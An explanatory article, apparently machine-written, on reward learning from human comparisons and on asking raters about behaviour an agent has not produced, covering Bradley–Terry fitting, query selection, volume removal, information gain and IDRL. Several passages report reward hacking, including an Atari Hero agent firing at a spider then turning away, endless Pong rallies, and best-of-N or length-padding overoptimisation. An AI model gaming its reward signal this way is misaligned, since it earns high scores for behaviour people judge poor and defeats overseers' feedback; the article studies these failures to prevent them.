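# Asking People to Rate Behaviour That a Reward-Learning Agent Has Not Produced

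## How agents learn a reward from human judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In the classic version, a designer writes the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for a video game, which already keeps a score, but hard for a household robot. Even a rule that looks sensible can reward the wrong thing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

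In reward learning, a program fits a reward function to human judgements instead of using one written by hand. People rate pieces of behaviour, or say which of two is better, and the program generalises from their answers to behaviour that nobody has judged. People nearly always judge something the agent has already done, but some researchers have also asked about behaviour it has not produced.

### States, actions and trajectories

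Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F.

- The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature.
- The *action* is what the agent does next: heater on or heater off.
- The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "on below 70°F, otherwise off". Many policies pick at random, with set probabilities.
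- The *dynamics* determine which state follows from a given state and action. Physics fixes them, and the agent cannot change them.
- The *reward* is 1 for each step at which the room is within 2 degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. To have some numbers, suppose that the heater warms the room by 2 degrees a step and that the room loses 1 degree a step without it. Starting from 65°F, the policy above switches the heater on three times, and the temperature goes to 67, 69 and 71. The last two readings are in range, so the total reward, or *return*, is 2. The sequence on, off, on would have led to 67, 66 and 68, with a return of 1. (Researchers often give later rewards a little less weight than earlier ones. The examples here leave that out.)

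In reward learning, nobody gives the agent a reward function. For example, a temperature-control agent can observe temperatures and flip a switch, but it has to learn from people which temperatures they like.

The same terms apply loosely to language models. As Lambert explains, the prompt is the state, the whole response is usually a single action, and the response does not determine the next prompt. When a model takes many steps to complete a task, the trajectory is long again.

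### The feedback cycle

The usual method goes back to 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them access to the true reward. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted its policy to raise the reward that the current reward model predicted.
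2. A program picked pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories. A *rater* watched both and marked one as better, or the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning fitted the *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how good a person would find a piece of behaviour, to all the comparisons collected so far.

The agent then continues training with the updated reward model. Each question to a rater is called a *query*. The rater may be a program instead of a person, as in many experiments where the researchers know the true reward and use it to generate the answers.

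This was practical because it took little human time. Raters needed three to five seconds for an average query and judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal in most Atari games, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed, including a backflip. They asked raters for comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

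In one side experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and then trained the agent on the resulting reward model. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on and on. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores highly under the reward model but that people would judge poor. Presumably the early clips, from an agent that could barely play, contained nothing like an endless rally, so no rater had the chance to mark one down.

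Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Judgements of what the current agent does, called *on-policy feedback*, correct errors only after they have happened. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, therefore call this feedback "only reactive". Late correction is harmless when the error is an endless rally in Pong, but not when a robot could injure someone. For such cases, they suggested asking people about hypothetical scenarios, so that the agent can be told an outcome is bad before it occurs.

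The cycle has since become a standard part of training language models. Lambert describes it as one of three components, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scheme in which people still judge samples from the model under training.

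### From comparisons to numbers

A rater says only "this one". To get from there to a reward, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)}$$

Here R is the return. The two thermostat trajectories have returns of 2 and 1, so the exponent is −1 and the probability that a rater prefers the better one is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The probability would be 0.88 if the gap in returns were 2, and 0.5 if there were no gap. Under this model, raters make mistakes more often when the returns are closer.

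To fit a reward model, the program works backwards from the raters' known answers, adjusting the unknown returns to make those answers as probable as possible. The usual penalty for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual answer. For the thermostat pair, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the better trajectory and 1.31 if the rater picked the worse one. If many raters saw this pair and 73% chose the better one, the total penalty would be smallest when the gap between the two returns was about 1, which is the correct value.

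Raters also make careless mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, with a 50/50 chance of either choice. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every predicted probability at 0.95, however strong the preference.

The formula expresses every preference through a single number per trajectory, so it cannot represent circular preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of returns fits all three preferences.

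There is also some disagreement about which pairs are worth comparing. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), who tune controllers for physical systems, argue in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* that a comparison is meaningful only if both trajectories start from the same state. Their controllers steer a system towards a resting point, and a trajectory that stays at that point beats any other, so the comparison reveals nothing about how well the other one was steered. Yet the clips in the 2017 experiments almost never started from the same state, and the method worked. The two positions are compatible because the methods start from different assumptions. In the classic form of the controllers' objective, resting at the target scores best whatever the parameters are, so a rater who confirms it adds no information. A neural network starts with no such assumption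 and has to learn preferences such as "70°F is better than 50°F".

### Picking a query and making one up

Human answers are the hardest part to obtain, so it helps to ask good questions. Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the program selects the examples that people label. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the gain with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on labels for 30 randomly chosen points got 70% of the remaining points right. It got 90% right when the 30 labelled points were instead near its current dividing line, where it was least certain.

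In that example the program chose from a *pool*, a set of existing points that lacked only labels. Christiano and colleagues did the same with clips of the agent's latest behaviour. They trained several reward models on different resamples of the data and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. This variation is called *ensemble disagreement*. It is a rough guide, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

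An agent can instead *generate* a query from scratch, but a human rater then has to be able to make sense of it. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Lang and Baum had a program compose images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were meaningless hybrids with no recognisable symbol. Generated queries worked very well for a laboratory robot that designed its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of random experiments. The label there was whether the yeast grew, so no person had to interpret the queries. Generated trajectories that people have to judge raise the same problem as the handwriting images, and *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) addresses it by trading informativeness against realism.

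El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried both approaches on one control problem. Their pool method ranks existing pairs by how uncertain the prediction is and how much the pair differs from earlier ones. Their generating method looks for a starting state that earlier queries have not covered and produces two new trajectories from it, one with the controller learned so far and one with a controller drawn at random from a collection. Both methods needed fewer queries than random selection to produce behaviour in line with the stated preferences. *CRED* (2026) varies the environment along with the trajectories, since a choice between two routes that is easy on one map may be more revealing on another.

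Behaviour the agent has not produced can come from a pool as well as from a generator, because a pool can hold recordings of other agents or of people. A generator can also produce exactly what the agent would have done anyway. But Kaufmann and colleagues report that most researchers fill the pool with trajectories from the agent's own training, so in practice the distinction between pooled and generated queries mostly matches the distinction between behaviour the agent has and has not produced.

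### Behaviour that the agent has not produced

"Not produced" covers several quite different situations, and the probability of a trajectory helps to separate them. It is a product of three kinds of factor:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = P_{\text{start}} \times \prod_{\text{steps}} \big( P_{\text{policy}} \times P_{\text{dynamics}} \big)$$

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the dynamics lead to the next state. A trajectory can be missing from the record because one of these probabilities is zero or tiny, or just by chance. For example, if a thermostat's mornings start between 55 and 68°F and the heater cannot bring the room above 85°F, the record will contain no morning that starts at 50°F and none in which the heater brings the room to 90°F.

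| Behaviour | Why it is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and likely, but not yet sampled | Chance: the agent has not run often enough | A morning that starts at 61°F |
| Possible, but never chosen by the current policy | The policy gives some action a probability of zero, or close to it | The heater stays on at 75°F |
| Reachable only from a different starting point | No usual starting state leads there | A room at 95°F in a heatwave |
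| Impossible in the environment | The dynamics rule out some step | The room jumps from 65 to 90°F in one step |

The boundaries follow definitions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). A trajectory is possible if the dynamics allow every step in it, and a state is reachable if some possible trajectory leads to it from a usual starting state. It is therefore possible for a room to cool from 95 to 94°F, although this will never happen in this thermostat's room.

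Behaviour that the agent has not produced yet, but eventually will, needs no special treatment because raters can judge it when it occurs. If the behaviour is rare and dangerous, though, that may be too late.

Most of the argument concerns actions that the current policy never chooses. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that queries about regions the policy may never visit can be wasted effort. Leike and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate precisely on states the agent has never visited, so that it draws the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad. The warning is much weaker during training than when the policy is nearly final, because the policy is about to change and the reward model determines how. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for 75°F, the heater will soon be on at 75°F. For a language model, "never chosen" is a matter of degree, since almost any text has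 some probability, but raters will in practice never see a response that would turn up once in a trillion samples.

States that the agent can reach only from a different starting point matter when people move it somewhere new. To ask people about these states, someone has to put the agent there. In a simulator that may take one command, but Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could do it. They point out that in complicated environments a state drawn at random will usually be unreachable.

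Many methods never ask people to rate impossible behaviour, which seems to be the only kind not worth a rater's time. For example, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) draws its queries only from trajectories that satisfy the system's dynamics. This requires knowing the dynamics. A program that has to learn them from data can get them wrong, and may then show raters a room that heats by 25 degrees in one step, with nothing to flag the error.

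### Rating and demonstrating

People can also show what they want by doing the task themselves. An imitation learner copies these demonstrations, while inverse reinforcement learning infers from them the reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

A demonstrator has to know how to behave nearly optimally, whereas a rater, as Leike and colleagues stress, only has to judge outcomes. Rating is therefore the better choice for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, which hardly anyone could steer by hand. Learning from demonstrations also limits performance, since a perfect imitator does no better than the person it copies. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Casper and colleagues point out that rating, in turn, assumes good behaviour is easier to recognise than to perform.

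The two differ even more for behaviour outside the record. An imitation learner's data pair each state the demonstrator entered with the action the demonstrator took. In any other state, the learner has to extrapolate. Even in familiar states, the data show that the demonstrator turned the heater on at 65°F, but not how bad it would have been to leave it off.

Skalse and colleagues proved that inferring a reward from demonstrations leaves it almost unconstrained in states that the demonstrator does not visit, even with unlimited trajectories from an optimal demonstrator. The trajectories show little more than that going to those states could not have been better than what the demonstrator did instead. If someone always holds a room near 70°F, their behaviour does not show whether 85°F would be a little stuffy or dangerous to a person asleep there. A rater who sees the room at 85°F can judge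 that, even if they have never heated a room that far.

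## What judgements of observed behaviour leave undecided

A reward model that fits every judgement people have given can still be wrong about behaviour they have not seen. The argument that feedback on produced behaviour is not enough runs as follows:

1. More than one reward function fits the same judgements.
2. Reward functions that agree on all the behaviour people have judged can disagree about the rest.
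3. An agent that optimises one of them may seek out behaviour that the reward model overrates, or never try behaviour that it underrates.
4. Judgements of what the agent produces then arrive after the damage, or never arrive.

Most of the disagreement is about how often the last step holds. People usually keep giving feedback while the agent learns, and that corrects many errors.

### Rewards that fit the same answers

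The remaining ambiguity about the reward is often harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Skalse and colleagues therefore judge a source of data by the task it is used for, and treat ambiguity as a problem only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in that task.

They also proved that comparisons determine the reward of every step the environment allows if raters compare every possible piece of trajectory with every other, over and over, and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. So comparison is mostly sound as a method, and the gaps come mainly from showing raters only some of the trajectories.

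Some gaps do come from the method. The earlier proof assumes that raters can compare clips of different lengths, but real clips are usually equally long. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, with clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step can change which behaviour is best without changing any predicted preference. For example, a robot that gets −1 for every step until it finds the exit of a maze will hurry, but if it gets +1 instead, it will stay inside for as long as it can. Over clips of 25 steps, this change adds 50 to every return, so the differences between returns stay the same. More clips of that length would not help to tell the two rewards apart, whether or not the agent had produced them.

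For a gap that the right question would close, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* uses the trolley problem. A train is heading down a track, and the conductor can divert it onto another. A consequentialist conductor wants as few people as possible to come to harm. A deontologist, in this simple version, refuses to divert the train onto anyone, whatever the numbers. Here are three situations, with made-up numbers:

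| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 1 | 4 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

If one of the tracks is always empty in training, or the current track has fewer people on it, the two moral views give the same answer every time. A thousand more judgements of such cases would leave a learner just as unsure which view the rater holds. Most of that uncertainty could be removed with a single judgement of a case with five people on the current track and one on the other, but that case almost never comes up, so someone has to construct it.

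The example is an illustration, not an experiment. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the ambiguity is harmless if the agent will never face such a choice. It matters if the choice is rare in training but later becomes more common or can do serious harm.

### A route the agent never takes

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. Raters have seen routes A and B and scored them 5 and 3. Nobody has seen route C, which is worth either 9 or −10, with equal odds. Its expected value is −0.5, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes A. It never takes C, so it never gets feedback on C, and more ratings of A and B leave its estimate of C at −0.5.

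Now suppose a reliable rater can say in advance what C is worth. Half the time the answer is 9, and the agent switches to C. The other half it is −10, and the agent stays with A. The expected result is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, up from 5, and the agent never risks the −10.

The agent could also find out by driving C once and then keeping to the better route. The expected totals are:

| Strategy | 1 trip | 4 trips | 10 trips |
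|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Try C once, then take the better route | −0.5 | 20.5 | 62.5 |
| Ask about C, then take the better route | 7 | 28 | 70 |

Trying C is worthwhile if there are at least four trips, so a far-sighted agent would try it. Asking is still better than trying by 7.5 points, minus a deduction for the rater's time, however many trips follow. The table also applies only if the robot survives a −10. If −10 stands for driving off a bridge, the robot has no later trips to make up the loss.

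The example favours asking by assuming that the rater is reliable and that somebody already knows about C. If the rater were right only three times in four, asking would be no use here, because even after a favourable answer C would be worth 4.25 on average, still less than A. In a real environment, C is one of countless unseen trajectories, and most of them are not worth asking about.

The example also shows that overestimates are more likely to be corrected than underestimates. If the reward model had wrongly put C at 9, the robot would have driven C and raters would have seen the result. When the model underestimates a behaviour, the agent avoids it, so raters don't get to judge it.

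### Small average error, large loss

A small average error in the reward model does not make all this unimportant. People measure that error on behaviour like that in the training data, but the agent then produces whatever scores highest, which may be unlike that data.

Suppose a language model gives one particular response once in 10,000 samples. The reward model, which scores responses from 0 to 1, gives this one a 1 when it deserves a 0, but scores every other response correctly. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, and a test on a few hundred fresh samples would probably miss the fault.

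Now add some optimisation. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If no other response scores a full 1, the bad response wins whenever it turns up:

- with N = 1, it wins 0.01% of the time;
- with N = 100, about 1%;
- with N = 10,000, about 63%.

The reward model and its average error stay the same throughout, but the harm from the one mistake grows. So does the *regret*, the true reward lost by following the chosen behaviour instead of the best available. The opposite mistake, giving a 0 to a rare response that deserves a 1, has the same average error and can also cause a large regret, because the program does not choose the best response even when it has drawn it.

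Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how bad this can get. Whatever method picks the response, there is some true reward and some reward model for which

$$\text{regret} \geq \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε² is the mean squared error on the original model's responses. C measures how poorly those responses cover the behaviour of some better policy. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the original model, averaged over the better policy's responses. If the better policy always gives a response that the original model gives once in 10,000 samples, C is 10,000. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the regret is then at least 0.25, a quarter of the scale.

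This is a worst case, and most reward models with an error this small would do better. But Huang and colleagues also saw the pattern in practice, on a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

More data of the same kind does not always help. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) constructed a choice among four actions in which the fitted reward approaches the true reward wherever the comparisons cover it well. But an agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward still gets at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best action would give, however many comparisons it has.

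Real faults are usually more ordinary than a single freak response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that has learned that people tend to prefer longer answers, which may be true of the answers in the data. Optimisation then leads the policy to pad its answers until they become less useful, while their scores keep rising.

### The case for waiting until the agent shows the mistake

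The argument so far applies to a reward model that stays fixed while the agent exploits it. Normally the reward model is still being updated with new feedback, which answers much of the argument.

The best-known evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games using human demonstrations and comparisons of clips. In most runs the rater was a program that read the true score. After successful runs, the researchers froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising as the true score collapsed.

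Jan Leike described what happened in Hero on the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The player earns points for shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand right next to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so the shot went the other way. The reward model gave a high reward because the shot looked as if it was about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could keep repeating this.

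Continued feedback closes this loophole, because raters mark the trick down once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With live feedback, they saw at most temporary drops in the score, mostly when the labels were noisy.

Asking people to rate only behaviour the agent has produced has considerable advantages. An optimiser searches for faults in a reward model far more thoroughly than a person could, and the raters then see the faults it has found. A question about imagined behaviour may concern a fault that no agent would ever have exploited. The clips also show real behaviour, so nobody needs a model of the environment to produce them.

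Coverage also tends to improve during training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that the policies an agent passes through on its way to a good one will often cover the good policy's behaviour much better than the original data did.

Ibarz and colleagues also requested comparisons between pairs of clips from the human demonstrations, which showed behaviour the agent had not produced, to cover more of each game. Performance did not change. On-policy feedback is probably enough for an agent that can fail freely in a simulator and explores it well.

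### When one occurrence is costly

Feedback that comes only after the agent has acted fails when a mistake is too harmful to allow even once. Besides injuries, Leike and colleagues mention a personal assistant sending an email it should never send and a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients.

The Atari procedure would be a poor safeguard here, because it relies on the agent repeating a behaviour. The rater saw at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps in a full run, or 0.7%. When the raters were people, they labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps. A sample like that will include a trick that the agent repeats thousands of times, but it will probably miss a disaster that happens once. People would notice a real disaster without any sampling, but only after it had happened.

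A faithful simulator removes much of the problem, because the agent can poison simulated diners and get feedback on that. The problem remains when nobody has such a simulator, or when the simulator leaves out the thing that goes wrong.

### When the agent never tries the better option

The Atari experiments also contain examples of this. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and additional feedback did not help in Hero. Points are rare in the first two games, so although feedback was plentiful, many comparisons were between two clips in which the agent did not score, and a rater can only call those a tie.

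Ibarz and colleagues did improve results in exactly these three games by automatically adding comparisons that ranked a demonstrator's clip above one of the agent's early clips. The agents already had the demonstrations to imitate, so the improvement must have come from the extra labels. This is slightly surprising, because comparisons between two demonstration clips had failed to help. A plausible explanation is that a learner gains more from a comparison that ranks unfamiliar behaviour above its own than from one that ranks two expert clips. The automatic labels also made results worse in Breakout, where the demonstrator played badly, which is a reason to have a person judge the clips.

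Language models can get stuck in the same way. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses a popular version of the feedback cycle for language models and calls it passive exploration, because only the model's own randomness ever turns up anything new. The paper contains a proof that, for some starting models, there is a substantial chance that no policy in the first T rounds comes close to the best one, for any T up to

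$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds. At β = 0.1 it is fewer than two, so the result is alarming only for weak penalties, and only for starting models that hardly ever give good responses.

A common remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes bonuses that overestimate uncertain rewards, so that the policy tries uncertain responses and people can judge them. This suits a language model in training, where trying a strange response is practically the same as asking about it, and does no harm because only a rater reads it. But a delivery robot with a large enough bonus would drive route C, and half the time it would get the −10.

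### When deployment differs from training

Feedback during training covers only the situations that occur in training. If people then move the agent somewhere else, the reward model may have to score steps that no rater could have seen. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of whole trajectories from the usual starting states leave the reward of unreachable steps completely undetermined, even with unlimited data. The reward model's predictions for those steps depend on how its neural network happens to generalise. In a navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, for example, agents that had trained in one corner of a map had not learned about a trap near the opposite corner, and often ended up in it when they started from that corner.

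Comparisons remain more informative than demonstrations when the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal odds. A demonstrator's choices depend only on the average reward of the two rooms, so rewards of 4 and 4, 8 and 0, or −10 and 18 would all produce the same behaviour. If the action always leads to the first room after deployment, it is worth 4, 8 or −10, and the demonstrations don't show which. A rater who sees where the robot ends up can tell these cases apart during training, but only if the robot enters the rooms.

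People can also correct the reward model by continuing to rate the agent's behaviour after deployment. This works as long as the agent's first mistakes in the new environment do little harm and somebody is still updating the agent.

Asking about the new situations in advance avoids the wait, but a correct answer does not guarantee correct behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in most of training but differs from it later. Suppose the two goals conflict in 1% of training situations, and the agent loses 1 point each time it pursues the wrong one. An agent that ignores the conflict loses only 0.01 points on average, and training may well stop there even if the reward model is right about every case. If the conflict arises in half of all situations after deployment, the average loss is 0.5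 points. The paper proves that training for the highest average reward permits this outcome, whereas an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case expected regret must avoid it.

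## Choosing which trajectory to ask about

Raters can answer a few hundred or a few thousand questions, but even a small environment has far more unseen trajectories than that. A learner therefore needs an *acquisition function*, a score for ranking possible queries by usefulness. Early scores measured how much an answer would narrow down the reward function. Some later ones measure how much the answer would help the agent decide what to do, which can be quite different.

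### How much one answer tells

Most of these methods keep a belief about the reward, which is a probability for each candidate reward function. To make this manageable, many assume that the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the length of a route and the metres of grass it crosses, so that only the weights are unknown. After each answer, they use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lower the rest.

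Suppose a delivery robot has two hypotheses about a customer, each with a probability of 50%. Either the customer wants parcels quickly, or the customer wants the lawn left alone. The robot shows a short route across the grass and a longer one along the pavement, and asks which is better. The usual measure of the robot's uncertainty is entropy, which for two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p is

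$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit at 50/50 and 0 when the robot is certain. The *information gain* of a query is the amount by which the entropy falls on average:

- If the customer's answers are always right, one answer settles the matter and the gain is 1 bit.
- If they are right 90% of the time, the belief moves to 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47. The gain is about 0.53 bits. Asking again, with a fresh and independent chance of error, brings the total to only 0.74 bits.
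- If the two routes are identical, the customer picks at random, the belief stays at 50/50 and the gain is 0.

There is an equivalent formula that is easier to compute:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\big]$$

H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will say. Some of that uncertainty can remain even if the learner knows the true reward R, because raters hesitate and make mistakes. The subtracted term measures this remainder. For the three cases above, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 and 1 − 1 = 0. A good query therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the rater can give with confidence.

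### Volume removal and the empty comparison

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a different score, *volume removal*. Each answer removes some of the mass in the space of possible weights. For example, weights that gave the rater's answer a probability of 0.9 lose 10% of their mass. The program looks for the query that will remove the most mass on average. It composes each query itself, as a pair of continuous driving trajectories that obey the car's dynamics. In a driving simulator, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not compose them. The researchers then tried it with human users.

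The expected volume removed by a query is

$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_{q} \bar{p}(q)^2$$

where p̄(q) is the probability that the learner currently gives to answer q, averaged over its whole belief. This is highest when the learner considers all the answers equally likely. The reason for the uncertainty plays no part, and that is a serious flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a comparison of a trajectory with itself always gets the highest possible score.

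In the robot example, such an empty comparison can score higher than the useful ones. The table gives both scores, first for a robot that considers the hypotheses equally likely and then for one that is already 70% sure the customer wants speed.

| Query | Volume removed (50/50) | Gain in bits (50/50) | Volume removed (70/30) | Gain in bits (70/30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass or pavement, answer always right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
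| Grass or pavement, answer right 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Two identical routes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

At 50/50, volume removal cannot tell the three apart. At 70/30, it ranks them in exactly the wrong order.

Bıyık and colleagues think the method worked anyway because its search was imperfect. The space of trajectory pairs has many local peaks, so the program usually stopped at a pair that scored below the optimum but was more informative than the empty one. The pairs could still be very hard to judge. If the speed a robot's owner prefers could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres a second, asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would cut the range in half, but nobody can see the difference.

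Other measures of uncertainty can have the same fault. A predicted preference is always close to 50/50 when the two trajectories are nearly identical, so the pool method of El Hasnaouy and colleagues also accounts for how far apart the trajectories are. Ensemble disagreement does not need this correction because every reward model in the ensemble predicts 50/50 for identical trajectories, which makes the disagreement zero.

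### Queries that are easy to answer

Information gain already penalises difficult questions, because a rater who struggles to tell the options apart gives noisy answers. Bıyık and colleagues compared it with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm. For each query, the program picked the best from 500,000 random candidates. With simulated raters, the program learned faster on every task when it used information gain, and the raters made fewer mistakes, particularly in the early questions.

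Fifteen people then compared the methods on two of the simulated tasks, and 12 did so on a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they less often reported that they could not tell the options in those questions apart. At the end, they saw one trajectory optimised for each of the two learned rewards, and on average they preferred the one that came from information gain.

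The same work also gives a rule for when to stop. If each question has a cost in the same units as the information, the program should stop once no question is expected to provide more information than its cost. For example, if the cost of the customer's time is 0.6 bits per question, the robot should not ask for an answer that is right 90% of the time. The cost can also reflect how confusing a question is. One cost the researchers tried is low when the two trajectories differ a lot in one feature and little in all the others, which helps the rater see what the question is about.

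Researchers can also direct the rater's attention by asking about the features directly. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds such questions to the comparisons. In a laboratory study on driving style, the rewards learned from this combination were significantly closer to what the participants wanted, and the participants liked the training better.

Programs choose these questions one at a time because finding the best sequence is intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with about three times as many questions, this method gets at least 95% of the information in the best sequence. A more worrying limitation is that all these scores depend on a model of the rater. If the program assumes that people are right 90% of the time but they are right 60% of the time, a question it scores at 0.53 bits yields only 0.03. A model calibrated on familiar behaviour could easily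 be that wrong about unfamiliar behaviour.

### Information about what to do

Knowing more about the reward does not always help an agent choose what to do. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot can make only four moves, and two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot can find the best route by asking about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

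Their method, IDRL, turns this into a procedure:

1. **Form plausibly optimal policies.** The program draws a reward function at random from its current belief and trains a policy that is best for it. It repeats this to get a set of candidates. (This is called Thompson sampling.) A policy that would be best only under a very improbable reward will rarely get into the set.
2. **Find the pair that matters most.** For every two candidates, the program computes how uncertain it is about the difference between their returns, and it keeps the pair with the greatest uncertainty.
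3. **Choose the query.** Among all the available queries, it picks the one whose answer is expected to say most about that difference.
4. **Ask and update.** The rater answers, the belief changes, and the program starts again, usually with some of the old candidates. At the end, it trains a final policy on the average reward under its belief.

With Ĝ for the believed return of a policy, D for the answers so far and I for information gain, steps 2 and 3 are

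$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat{G}(\pi) - \hat{G}(\pi') \mid D\big)$$

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q} I\big(\hat{G}(\pi_1) - \hat{G}(\pi_2);\, \text{answer to } q \mid D\big)$$

If the belief is a bell curve, entropy grows with variance, so the program only has to find the pair of routes whose difference in return has the largest variance, and then the query that would reduce that variance the most. Suppose the robot's estimates of the foods' values are independent, with variances of 9 for the cherry, 9 for the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. One route collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn. The cherry cancels out, so the difference between the returns has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. An exact rating of the apple would reduce this to 1, and an exact rating of the corn would reduce it to 4. Rating the cherry or the pear would leave it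 at 5, even though those foods have the most uncertain values.

Lindner and colleagues use the difference in returns rather than the more obvious target, the identity of the best policy, because the program could not feasibly keep a probability for every possible policy. Trying to identify the best policy could also waste questions on choosing between two policies that are almost equally good.

The gains were large in a task where a simulated robot must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the regret for two robot bodies after 20 ratings of short clips.

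| Query selection | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

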